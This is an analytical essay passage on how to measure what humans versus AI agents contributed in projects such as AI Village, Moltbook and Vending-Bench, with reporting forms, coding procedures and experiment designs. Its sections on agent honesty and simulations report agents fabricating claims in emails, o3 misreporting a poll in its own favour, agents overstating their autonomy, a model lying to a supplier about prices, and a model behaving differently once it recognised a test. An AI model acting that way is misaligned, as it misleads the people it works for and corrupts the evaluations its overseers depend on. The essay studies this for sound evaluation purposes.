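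Authors also had to rate AI's contribution to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. For each, they chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI, with the middle two divided at 50%. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that 23.3% of submissions claimed at least 95% AI at every stage, but only 14.9% of accepted papers did. They conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance.

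The evidence for that is weak. The conference accepted 48 papers, so 14.9% is about seven papers, and four more would have closed the gap. The share of papers that claimed a majority AI contribution at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

A bigger problem is that "95%" has no unit. It could refer to hours, words, lines of code or decisions. A person who spends five minutes choosing the research question has contributed almost nothing measured in hours but a great deal measured in decisions. The written explanations on the same checklist are more useful because they describe what people did. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper about software for spaced learning, explains that people supplied the research direction and some existing papers, reviewed the analysis, and finished the parts of the writing that the AI couldn't manage after several attempts.

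The bands also depend on how authors want their work to be seen. James Zou, an organiser of a conference for AI authors, told Science that people have an incentive to hide or minimise their use of AI, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. At his conference the incentive runs the other way. Min Min Fong, an economist who worked with AI on one of the three papers that won an award there, said afterwards that "the core scientific work still remains human-driven". By contrast, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that its researchers used for parts of the research behind a paper they submitted to an ordinary conference. It calls the agent a tool and the paper the work of human researchers. The two collaborations may not have differed as much as the labels suggest.

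Levels of autonomy have a similar weakness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" here means a user who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, not the people who run an experiment. The essay treats autonomy as a decision by the designer, separate from what the agent can do, so a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

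The roles are a good way to describe what operators intend, but they don't describe what happened, because people change roles during a run. The Village's staff are mostly observers, but they act as approvers when an agent wants to email a stranger, and Binksmith was at least a consultant when he told the agents to use a park. Assigning one role to the whole run would hide that instruction, which was the act that mattered most.

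### A reporting form

The right-hand column of the one-page form below gives the entries for the Village's second fundraiser, in April 2026. "Unknown" means that AI Digest hasn't published a figure. AI Digest hasn't rated its own interventions, so the intervention levels are an outsider's estimates.

| Item | What to enter | AI Village fundraiser, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The outcome and the stated degree of autonomy | Agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, working "almost entirely autonomously" |
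| Kickoff | Full text, with any advice marked | Raise as much as possible for a charity of their choice; advice to pick a widely known one |
| Planned role of operators | Observer, approver, consultant and so on, for each type of act | Observers; approvers of messages to strangers |
| Running time | Hours, agent-hours and operators' hours | About 60 hours; about 240 agent-hours, plus those of two agents who joined in the last days; operators' hours unknown |
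| Steering messages | Number by type and level | At least three entries: a corrected target (level 0–2), a new rule on outreach (unknown), encouragement to be creative (level 0–2); total unknown |
| Scaffold fixes | Number, dates, repair or solution | At least one: the approval tool, added twelve days in; others unknown |
| Restarts and abandoned runs | Every earlier start with this goal | No restart reported; other agents had nearly the same goal in 2025 and raised $1,984 |
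| Suggestions | Received, adopted, decisive | At least six received and five adopted; none known to be decisive |
| Tasks people did | Task, hours, hands or judgement | Staff reviewed messages to strangers (judgement); hours and other tasks unknown |
| Requests for permission | Approved, refused, unanswered, typical wait | Numbers unknown; several were waiting at one point, and a bug lost the first day's requests |
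| Source of the money | People and dollars by closest link to the project | 17 donors; two had dealt with the agents before; the other 15 unknown |

Only about $210 of the donations came in after Binksmith corrected the target, so what the staff wrote from then on can account for at most about 41% of the total, less than the half needed for level 3. The advice in the kickoff could have had a larger effect because it influenced every donation, and nobody knows how much a less famous charity would have raised.

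Five of the six suggestions came from one supporter, Minuteandone. The list is certainly incomplete, because it includes only suggestions that someone later wrote about. AI Digest could probably fill in many of the unknowns, since every request for permission goes through its tool.

### Gaming, cost and the penalty for openness

An operator can lower every number on the form while helping the agent just as much. It can pack several instructions into one message, put advice in the kickoff, fix the scaffold the day before the start, or let idle agents run up hours, which lowers the hourly rates. The counting rules address some of this by splitting messages into entries, printing the kickoff, and showing raw totals next to the rates. Fixes made before the start still don't show up in the counts, and the convention used for credit assigns them to the agent anyway. An operator can also rate its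 own decisive message as level 1. An outside rater could challenge that rating, but only if the message is on the list, which depends on the run record.

A worse effect of gaming would be that operators hold back help people need. Safety drivers are supposed to take over if they have any concern, but a company that wanted a better rate could encourage them to wait. The Village's staff refuse emails that would waste strangers' time, but they would have a reason to let more through if each refusal made their agents look worse. Refusals should therefore count as evidence about the agent's judgement and never as a mark against the staff. Nobody should rank operators by their totals, either.

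Classifying and rating messages is manageable for a closed run like the Village's, where five messages a week at five minutes each would take 25 minutes. Software can count the requests for permission. For an open chat with hundreds of viewers, a sample of a few days would have to do. Classifiers can help, as they did at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they need checking by hand, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Detailed explanations can be limited to what matters most. When the California DMV wanted data on sudden braking, it dropped a requirement to describe every contributing factor because of the manual work involved, but it kept plain-language descriptions for system failures.

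The hardest objection to answer is that openness exposes an operator to more criticism. AI Digest attracts detailed criticism partly because it publishes its agents' chat, while an operator who releases only a headline gives critics nothing to examine. Consumer Watchdog likewise used the reports of California's self-driving car companies to argue that their cars weren't ready.

Readers can reduce the penalty for reporting interventions by treating a missing number as unknown, not as zero. An operator who reports five interventions has then made a stronger case than one who reports nothing, because the second might have made fifty. For this to work, operators have to write "0" when they mean it, as California now requires of its car companies. Organisers can also ask everyone to fill in the same form, as Agents4Science did, so that nobody stands out for doing so. A conference can reject an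 incomplete submission, but nobody has that power over a public experiment such as a shop or a livestream, so journalists and funders need to ask for the numbers before repeating an operator's claims.

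## Checking the counts against the record

An operator who fills in a reporting form is counting its own interventions, so readers have good reason to trust the numbers only if someone else could check them. An outsider who wants to check them needs:

- the complete log of messages and actions, because one missing day could be the day the staff rescued the project
- a dated list of software changes, because the log alone doesn't show whether an agent improved or got a better tool
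- the other channels that reach the agent, such as email, Discord and social media
- a record of the outcome that neither the agents nor the operators can edit

For a fundraiser, the outcome record is easy to get. When Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported early progress in the second campaign, it said the total came directly from Every.org and from DonorDrive, the software behind MSF's own fundraising pages. The agents also published the total on their website and in a file for other programs to read, but a careful reader would check Every.org, because the agents made those copies themselves. Even the Every.org page proves only that the payments were made. The agents advertised "distinct human donors", but two names on a list could belong to one person.

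### Accounts that disagree

The published accounts of the Village's early runs don't always match:

| Detail | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first fundraiser | 30 days (season recap) | 38 days (timeline) |
| First day of the Village | 1 April 2025 (Binksmith) | 2 April 2025 (timeline and released data) |
| Guests at the 2025 event | 23 (newsletter headline) | About 25 (timeline) |
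| Pizzas at the event | Three (season recap) | Two (an eyewitness in the chat) |

The fundraiser ran from 2 April to 9 May, which is 38 calendar days but 28 weekdays, so "30" may be a rough count of the days when the agents were running. Neither this discrepancy nor the difference of one pizza affects anyone's conclusions.

The timeline on AI Digest's website gives 15 "agent hours" for the week of 25 August 2025. Seven agents each ran for three hours a day on five days that week, which makes 105 agent-hours, so the published figure must be hours per agent. Dividing the number of staff messages by 15 would overstate messages per agent-hour sevenfold.

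Day numbers can mislead too. The timeline's numbers include weekends, although the agents didn't run on most of them. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the page that accompanies the project's released transcripts, instead describes the day count as going up daily, "skipping most weekends". If the count skipped weekends, day 38 would fall on 23 May 2025, two weeks after the first campaign closed. Someone who converted the numbers by hand could place a software change weeks or months from its real date, so the page sensibly tells researchers to rely on the timestamps.

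Another discrepancy concerns the agents' emails to charities in October 2025, which promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The timeline's summary reports no responses, but *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Village's own study of false statements, found that the charity Heifer International had replied to two of the agents and turned both down. Nobody took up the tool in either account, but the agents later described the refusals as an endorsement, which a reader would not learn from the timeline.

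A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies. AI Digest explains that the model doesn't see inside the agents' computer sessions. It relies on sources like the chat, where agents tell each other what they have done, so its summaries can repeat an agent's exaggeration in neutral language. Claude Opus 4's claim to have finished more than 50 test tasks probably got onto the timeline this way.

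### Agents as witnesses

Agents' own statements are weak evidence even when they haven't been summarised. gemini-3-1-pro described 12 agents as working "entirely on our own" on the second fundraiser, but AI Digest had given the goal to only four. In a later post, gemini-3-1-pro mentioned "a strict rule from our human admins" about contacting people. The phrase "on our own" may only have meant that no person was typing the posts, but readers couldn't distinguish that from the broader claim that no person was directing the work, which was false.

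The post with the phrase "on our own" also asks for a sixth donor to help beat the previous year's total, mistakenly given as $232. Binksmith corrected that figure, and gemini-3-1-pro gave the right one in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, but a reader who finds only the earlier post will get the wrong record.

Agreement among agents is weak evidence for a count. Several of them remembered o3's invented list of 93 contacts only because they had copied it from one another, so their four memories are only one source.

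Agents can be just as wrong about what stopped them, and an operator who accepts their account will log the agent's failure as a software fault. According to the timeline, the agents in the September 2025 debate tournament could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. For weeks in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how it withdrew the claim after running basic network tests.

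The November 2025 study of false statements provides the fullest evidence on this. It covers 16 models that had each run for dozens to hundreds of hours. Its largest set of material is the roughly 300 emails that the Claude models sent that autumn. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, and only a few dozen reached a person.

A false claim about the charity Heifer grew as agents repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Within dozens of emails, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received from Heifer, and its memory contained both that refusal and Sonnet's version. In the emails about a puzzle game, the models mostly began accurately and started inventing things after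 five to ten messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers.

There is less evidence about the other models. GPT-5 sent seven emails with the same kind of made-up claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, and o3 sent none. But during preparations for the 2025 event, o3 had misreported a public poll of viewers on whether it should stay in charge. It announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the poll and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

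AI Village found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to lie. This is weak evidence about intent, because when Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented usage figures, it wrote in its reasoning only that such figures would demonstrate relevance. Intent hardly matters to someone checking a success claim, because a mistake in a log misleads them as much as a lie does.

The operator did the study itself, largely from examples its staff picked. It gives no number for "most" and didn't sample the emails at random. Gemini's seven truthful emails out of seven are also weak evidence, because they rule out only error rates above about 35%, and the Claude models went wrong at about the point where Gemini stopped. Still, an operator has little reason to exaggerate its agents' dishonesty, so the broad finding is credible.

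### The released transcripts

In June 2026 AI Digest made the Village's data available to researchers. It describes the data as a nearly complete export of about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories that the agents wrote for themselves, and 37,000 computer sessions containing 1.14 million steps, with screenshots. The screenshots are the most useful part for checking claims because they show what was on an agent's screen when it reported success. AI Digest warns researchers that agents misreport and advises them to check for themselves.

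An outsider could check some of the seven counts with this material, but not all of them:

| Count | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering messages | Chat messages, with speaker and time | The exact prompts, so changes to standing instructions show up only in the list of software changes |
| Scaffold fixes | A dated list of software changes | The code, so readers depend on the staff's descriptions |
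| Restarts and abandoned runs | The sequence of about 45 goals, with dates | Any trial runs before the launch |
| Suggestions | Chat, and screenshots of emails that agents opened | Discord, and conversations between staff and outsiders |
| Tasks people did | Mentions in the chat | Hours, and anything done away from the screen |
| Approvals and refusals | The agents' logged actions | A separate table of requests and decisions |
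| Insiders | Names in the chat | Viewers' accounts |

The last gap is deliberate. To get access, researchers must agree not to try to identify anyone, so outsiders can't match donors to viewers. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the count of donors who were viewers, but it means only the operator, AI Digest, can establish who gave the $1,984.

Researchers must also agree to cite the project, report their publications, and not train AI systems on the data without permission. The staff review each request by hand, so they could turn away a critic, although nothing suggests that they have. A rejected critic could still read the day-by-day chat transcript on the website. The staff also replaced passwords and some screenshots that contained personal information, and they admit that many of the hidden screenshots were harmless. They have withheld the raw record of every prompt but may share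 it separately with vetted researchers.

Outsiders were studying the Village before the release. Two unaffiliated observers spent many hours watching the public site and wrote AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Since then AI Digest has listed a guest post about Gemini 2.5 Pro's growing misbehaviour and a piece on persuasion between two agents, and it offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the data. The research programme MATS runs a stream in which people look for new findings in the transcripts or run their own version of the Village, according to MATS's *AI Village*. None of the listed titles is about how much people helped the agents, so nobody seems to have checked the staff's figure of one to four steering messages a week against the log. Checking it would take little work, because the chat records every staff message.

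### A procedure for labelling interventions

Counting messages takes an afternoon, but deciding what each one contributed takes judgement, and two readers of the same log may judge differently. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. **Draw the episodes.** Take every staff message from the closed-chat period, a random sample of viewers' messages from 2025, and a random sample of computer sessions with no recorded human contact. The quiet sessions are there to catch help that arrived some other way, such as an email.
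2. **Label them blind.** Cut each episode off before the goal's outcome is known. Two people who haven't followed the project then label it separately, giving the type of intervention, whether it supplied hands or judgement, and what they think the agents would have done without it.
3. **Report the agreement.** Calculate how often the two agreed before they discuss anything. A third person then settles the differences.
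4. **Publish the labels.** Give every label, including the ones that the third person overruled, with a link to the moment in the log.

The blind step guards against hindsight. Blinding will be imperfect because agents often claim success early, but a coder who has read the 2025 log only up to the instruction to use a park can still forecast the outcome without knowing it.

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. Four researchers, working in pairs, independently decided which of 234 transcripts of industry talks to keep, and a final judge settled disagreements, leaving 138. They relied mainly on a language model for the analysis. That would be risky with the Village's logs, because a model reading the chat could repeat the agents' version of events, as the timeline's summaries sometimes do.

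Checking quiet sessions requires a large sample. Finding no unreported help in 100 random sessions rules out only rates above about 3%, and 3% of 37,000 sessions is about 1,100.

The agreement figure also needs care, because decisive interventions are rare. Suppose two coders label 100 episodes. They agree that 5 were decisive and that 85 weren't, and each calls another 5 decisive that the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of the episodes, which sounds excellent. But each coder called only 10% decisive, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the remaining room they filled:

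κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The two coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 episodes that either of them called decisive. A report based on these labels should give the number of decisive interventions as a range from 5 to 15.

If two coders each spent five minutes on an episode, labelling 200 episodes would take them about 33 hours in total. The Village's website can link to any moment by day and time, so a reader could check a disputed label in a minute. The published labels should describe people by role, such as "staff" or "viewer", to respect the terms of access.

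### Inferring human control from posting times

Many agents act in public without anyone publishing a log. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Posts in which agents claimed consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and threatened humanity soon made headlines. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to identify which accounts people had been steering.

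The method relies on the fixed schedules of most Moltbook agents, whose software wakes them at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which makes its posting less regular. Li measures this irregularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours scores about 0.1. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours scores above 1.4, although it also posts every four hours on average.

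Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and classified every account with at least five:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts that had posted enough to classify. The other 46,094, or 82% of the total, had posted too little, so the method classified under 10% of all accounts as human-influenced and under 3% as autonomous.

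Li also traced six viral themes to the first post containing certain keywords. None came from a clearly autonomous account, and three came from irregular ones. But the keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first post to use such a word isn't necessarily the one that started the theme.

Li has no accounts already known to be human-steered or autonomous on which to test the method. The main check uses an outage of about 44 hours at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that the human-steered agents returned first. But the paper also attributes a high share of autonomous accounts in the days after the restart to those agents needing no reconnection and returning before the people did. The two explanations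 contradict each other, and the check supports the method only if the first is right.

The outage may also have made regular accounts look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the fortnight, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced. If the outage stayed in the data, it alone would make many of the accounts that returned afterwards look irregular.

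Agents can also choose not to post when they wake. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each waking, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its wakings scores 0.71 and falls into the unclear group, even if no human is involved. It has to post at more than three out of four wakings to count as autonomous.

Other researchers have found irregular accounts that can't be human. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active accounts and found 99 irregular, with median gaps under four minutes. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't directly refute Li's classification. They do show that irregular timing is compatible with full automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary causes of irregular timing, such as a reply to a mention, a retry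 after an error or a laptop shutting down. It concludes that irregular timing is only evidence, though regular timing can be conclusive.

Even the stronger half of that rule has limits for assigning credit, because timing may show whether someone prompted a post but not whose idea it was. A regular schedule is good evidence that software triggered the posts, but a person may have written the instructions that the agent follows every four hours. The first version of Li's paper reported that timing "converges" with signs of human involvement in the content and in the accounts' owners. With more data, Li found no significant association between timing and either of these, and now treats them as separate dimensions.

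Timing works better for detecting automation and shared control. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which is unlikely to happen by chance among independent agents. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a later study of online markets, uses Li's approach but claims only to find "automation-consistent behavior". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is similarly cautious about Moltbook, stating that it didn't check whether all the accounts were non-human.

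The Village's 2025 transcripts could supply some of the known cases that Li lacks, since they record when viewers prompted an agent and what it did next. The agents ran for only a few hours a day, so a test would first have to exclude nights and weekends.

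## Experiments that would separate the contributions

A verified count can show that staff sent the Village's agents five messages in a week, but not what the agents would have done with four. Counts can also mislead readers about the messages' effects, because operators write most when a run is going badly. If they send ten messages in a bad week and none in a good one, someone comparing the weeks might conclude that the messages did harm.

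Measuring a contribution requires comparing otherwise similar attempts with and without it. A coin toss should decide which attempts get help. If the operators decide, they will tend to help struggling agents, and help will again look harmful.

### Comparisons an operator could run

The easiest step is to freeze the scaffold, which means announcing that the model, prompts, tools and memory settings will stay the same for a stated period, such as eight weeks. Everything in that period is the work of one agent, as in Zhang's second run of Pokémon Blue. If a fault stops the run altogether, the operators can fix it, end the frozen period there and start another. A freeze would be a real sacrifice for AI Digest, because it adds a model to the Village whenever a leading company releases one. Freezing doesn't measure any effect by itself, but it keeps conditions steady enough for other comparisons.

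Operators can test changes to the scaffold one at a time by introducing each change at different sites on different dates. Anthropic had Project Vend shops in San Francisco, New York and London, so it could have added the customer database to one shop per month, in random order. If profits rose in all three at once, the cause would probably be something else, such as employees tiring of haggling. If each shop improved soon after getting the database, the database would be the likely cause. But three shops have only six possible orders, so there is a one-in-six chance that the order drawn would match improvements with some other cause. With four shops, the chance is one in 24, or about 4%. Each shop would also need its own copy of Claudius, because a single agent would carry what it learned from the database to the other shops.

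An experiment on viewer chat would need to run two teams of the same models in parallel, with the same starting memories and goal, and let viewers write to only one of them. Chat can raise money both by giving the agents advice and by making viewers feel involved. Tekofsky thinks the lack of human involvement helped to lower the 2026 total. A third team, whose viewers could talk to each other but not to the agents, would help to separate the two effects. The experiment would have to assign viewers to teams at random, because otherwise the most enthusiastic would choose the team they could talk to.

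A smaller version would use a single team. Each Monday, when the staff set a new goal, they could toss a coin to decide whether the chat opens that week. After 44 goals, they would have roughly 22 open weeks and 22 closed ones. The goals differ, so someone who didn't know which weeks were open would have to rate the results on a common scale. A bigger problem is that the agents would remember advice during closed weeks, which would make the chat look less useful than it is.

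The best test of a single message is to replay the run from a saved state with the message removed. The park instruction of 2025 is the obvious candidate. The staff would restore the agents' memories, files and chat as they stood on day 70 and start 40 copies of the team, 20 with Binksmith's message and 20 without it. They would then count how many teams in each group chose a public park within eight days. If none of the 20 teams without the message did, that would rule out a chance above about 14% that a team would choose a park without it.

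A replay can't reset the outside world, however. Replayed agents shouldn't email real libraries about an event that won't happen, so someone would have to write the replies, or the replay would have to stop before the agents need any. Replays also have to happen while the model is still available. Binksmith says that agents sometimes leave the Village because the company behind the model has shut it down.

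Researchers already do this with short software tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating, with and without one added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

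A baseline shows what the same audience would do without the agent. For a fundraiser, it could be a volunteer with the agent's hours, accounts and restrictions, or a template page that nobody changes after the launch. A charity that wants to replace a volunteer with an agent needs the volunteer comparison, while the template page shows whether three weeks of agent activity adds anything. Neither separates the effect of the agent's work from the effect of its novelty, so a third option would be a page that an agent writes once and then leaves alone. Donors would know that an AI was asking, but they would get none of the tweets, videos and games.

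All of these comparisons work better if the operators declare the measure of success, the end date and the number of runs in advance. The 2026 agents first planned to finish on 10 April, when they had $235, but the campaign continued and reached $510. This wasn't improper, but an operator who can move the end date can also choose a flattering one. If an operator can also pick among five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will look good about 23% of the time.

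### A fundraiser with four cells

A fundraiser could test two factors at once, the fundraiser (an agent or a template page) and the audience (existing followers or new people). Suppose that 2,000 subscribers to AI Digest's newsletter take part, along with 2,000 people from a partner's mailing list who have never heard of the Village. Lots send half of each group to an agent's page and the other half to a template page for the same charity. After three weeks, the invented results are:

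| Donors | Existing followers | New audience |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 34 | 8 |
| Template page | 17 | 6 |

Each cell reveals something different:

- **Template page, new audience (6).** This is what the charity and a decent page bring in on their own.
- **Template page, existing followers (17).** These people would give to almost anything AI Digest put in front of them, so the agent can't claim them.
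- **Agent, new audience (8).** This is the best evidence of fundraising skill, because these people had no attachment to the project.
- **Agent, existing followers (34).** This cell is the most like the real campaigns, and alone it can't show why anyone gave.

The other three cells let us divide the 34 donors by cause. The charity and the page account for 6. Using an agent instead of the template adds 2 among new people, and showing the template page to followers instead of new people adds 11. The remaining 15 gave only because an agent was asking people who already followed the project. A headline of "34 donors" would credit the agent with all of them, although it brought in only two more than the template did among new people.

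The design tests whether an agent can persuade people who reach its page, but not whether it can find them. Finding supporters is a large part of fundraising, so the operators could also give the agent a separate link to spread and count the donors who arrive through it. They would also need to keep the agents' public posts out of the comparison, since a tweet from the followers' agent could affect whether a stranger donates.

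### How many donors it would take

Statisticians often model counts like these with the Poisson distribution, which fits when many people each have a small, independent chance of donating. The real 2026 fundraiser had 17 donors, which under this model gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 27 for the average number of donors if the campaign were repeated many times.

The difference between 17 and 34 donors is only just statistically significant. If the agent and the template were equally effective with followers, each of the 51 donors would be equally likely to appear on either page, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 34 would happen about 2.4% of the time. Even with twice as many donors on one page as on the other, the result is not far below the usual 5% threshold. Among the new people, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 8 would happen about 79% of the time, so those cells give no evidence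 of a difference. The estimate of 15 donors who needed both the agent and the following is also uncertain. Its standard error is the square root of 34 + 17 + 8 + 6, or about 8, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 31.

Even the 2.4% figure assumes that donors act independently, but followers of one project read the same posts and see each other's names on the donation page, and one gift can prompt another. If this makes the variance of the counts twice as large, the chance of such an uneven split rises to about 9%, and the doubling no longer passes the threshold.

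An operator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in donors would need about 25 donors on the weaker page and 50 on the stronger one. Detecting a 50% improvement would take about 80 and 120. These figures again assume independent donors. Dollar totals would be noisier than donor counts, because one large gift can outweigh a dozen small ones. The Village's two fundraisers had 26 and 17 donors.

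Each cell also has only one agent, which may have had a lucky or unlucky three weeks, and more donors wouldn't solve that problem. Separating luck from skill requires several copies of the agent in each cell, each with its own audience, and few projects have enough followers for that.

### Vending-Bench

A simulation avoids the shortage of donors and customers by replacing them with software. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent looks for products with a search engine and emails wholesalers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies. A second agent fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash in place of a person.

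An equation simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o picks a usual price, the number sold at that price, and a *price elasticity*, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If the elasticity is −2, charging 10% more than usual reduces sales by about 20%. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds random noise.

Every model therefore has the same customers and gets the same help. When a model stops using its tools, the software sends it a standard reminder to carry on. This is a kind of steering, but every model gets it under the same conditions, so it can't be favouritism towards one of them.

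The main finding was that luck matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Anyone who had seen only that run or only the best one would have misjudged the model's ability to run a shop.

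One person also played the simulation for five hours and ended with $844. Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times as high, but the human result is a weak baseline. It came from a single attempt by someone new to the task, and by the paper's figures it covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. Backlund and Petersson add that a person's results would probably vary much less from run to run.

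They also changed one setting at a time, using the smaller model GPT-4o mini. Raising the daily fee to $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the model tended to wait for the next day instead of working. Starting with $2,500 instead of $500 brought slightly more sales, but the runs varied too much for a clear conclusion. Even in a simulation, five runs per setting can be too few to detect a moderate effect.

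Andon Labs has since replaced the test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the machine for a full simulated year and the score is its bank balance at the end, so the old and new scores aren't comparable. The latest averages come from Andon Labs and, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, from a Chinese AI news outlet, in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026):

| Participant | Balance after one year |
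|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (12th) | $9,628 |
| Strong human strategy, estimated | about $63,000 |

The human figure is Andon Labs' estimate, reported in *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model earned about 26% of it. Models had already beaten the old human baseline but fall far short of the new one, partly because the new one is based on a skilled strategy instead of one newcomer's result.

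The order of some models is also uncertain. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 gap between them means little. The gap of more than $4,000 between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is much more convincing.

Repeating a simulated year is fairly cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports model fees of $104 per simulated year with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The company ran each new model six times, at a total of about $620 for Sol. Six runs of Astra would cost about $4,900. The Village costs roughly $10,000 a month, which pays for one attempt at each goal.

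### From simulated shops to real ones

The equation's simulated customers could only buy at the posted price or not buy, but the employees who used the first real shop, in Anthropic's office, could also talk to Claudius. One offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Another pointed out that the shop's $3 Coke Zero was next to a staff fridge with free Coke Zero, and Claudius kept selling it.

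The simulation predicted breakdowns better than profits. In the office, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer, and then sent emails to Anthropic's security team. This resembled the simulated run in which Sonnet wrote to the FBI. The two best models made a profit in most simulated runs, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

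Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to make the second version of its simulation harder. Suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Real shops still produce situations that nobody thought to simulate, and Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far". When an employee reported shoplifting in the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

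The simulation also makes a shop's costs unrealistically low. Its vending machine costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. A model can therefore earn thousands of dollars in the simulation without the skill Luna most needed, finding enough customers to cover a lease.

Comparing a real shop with a simulated one can't show progress either. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* compares the collapse of the *Wall Street Journal*'s shop with the roughly $8,000 that Claude Opus 4.6 later made in Vending-Bench 2, and calls the newer model an apparent "major improvement". It may well be one, but besides the change of model, a simulation replaced the shop and an equation replaced the journalists. A fair test would run Opus 4.6 in the newsroom, or the newsroom's models in the simulation.

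Some simulated profits might not be achievable with real suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a rival wholesaler that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or warn other suppliers. An advantage of the simulation is its full record, which lets Andon Labs count a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

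Capable models can also recognise the simulation. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and remembered the original paper, including the elasticity, usual price and basic sales assigned to each product. According to 新智元, the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, and Fable 5.2 still made far more than Fable 5.1's $5,422. The main reason for simulating is weaker if a model behaves differently in a test than in a shop, and peralice's result suggests that Fable 5.2 sometimes does.

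### The case for a field experiment

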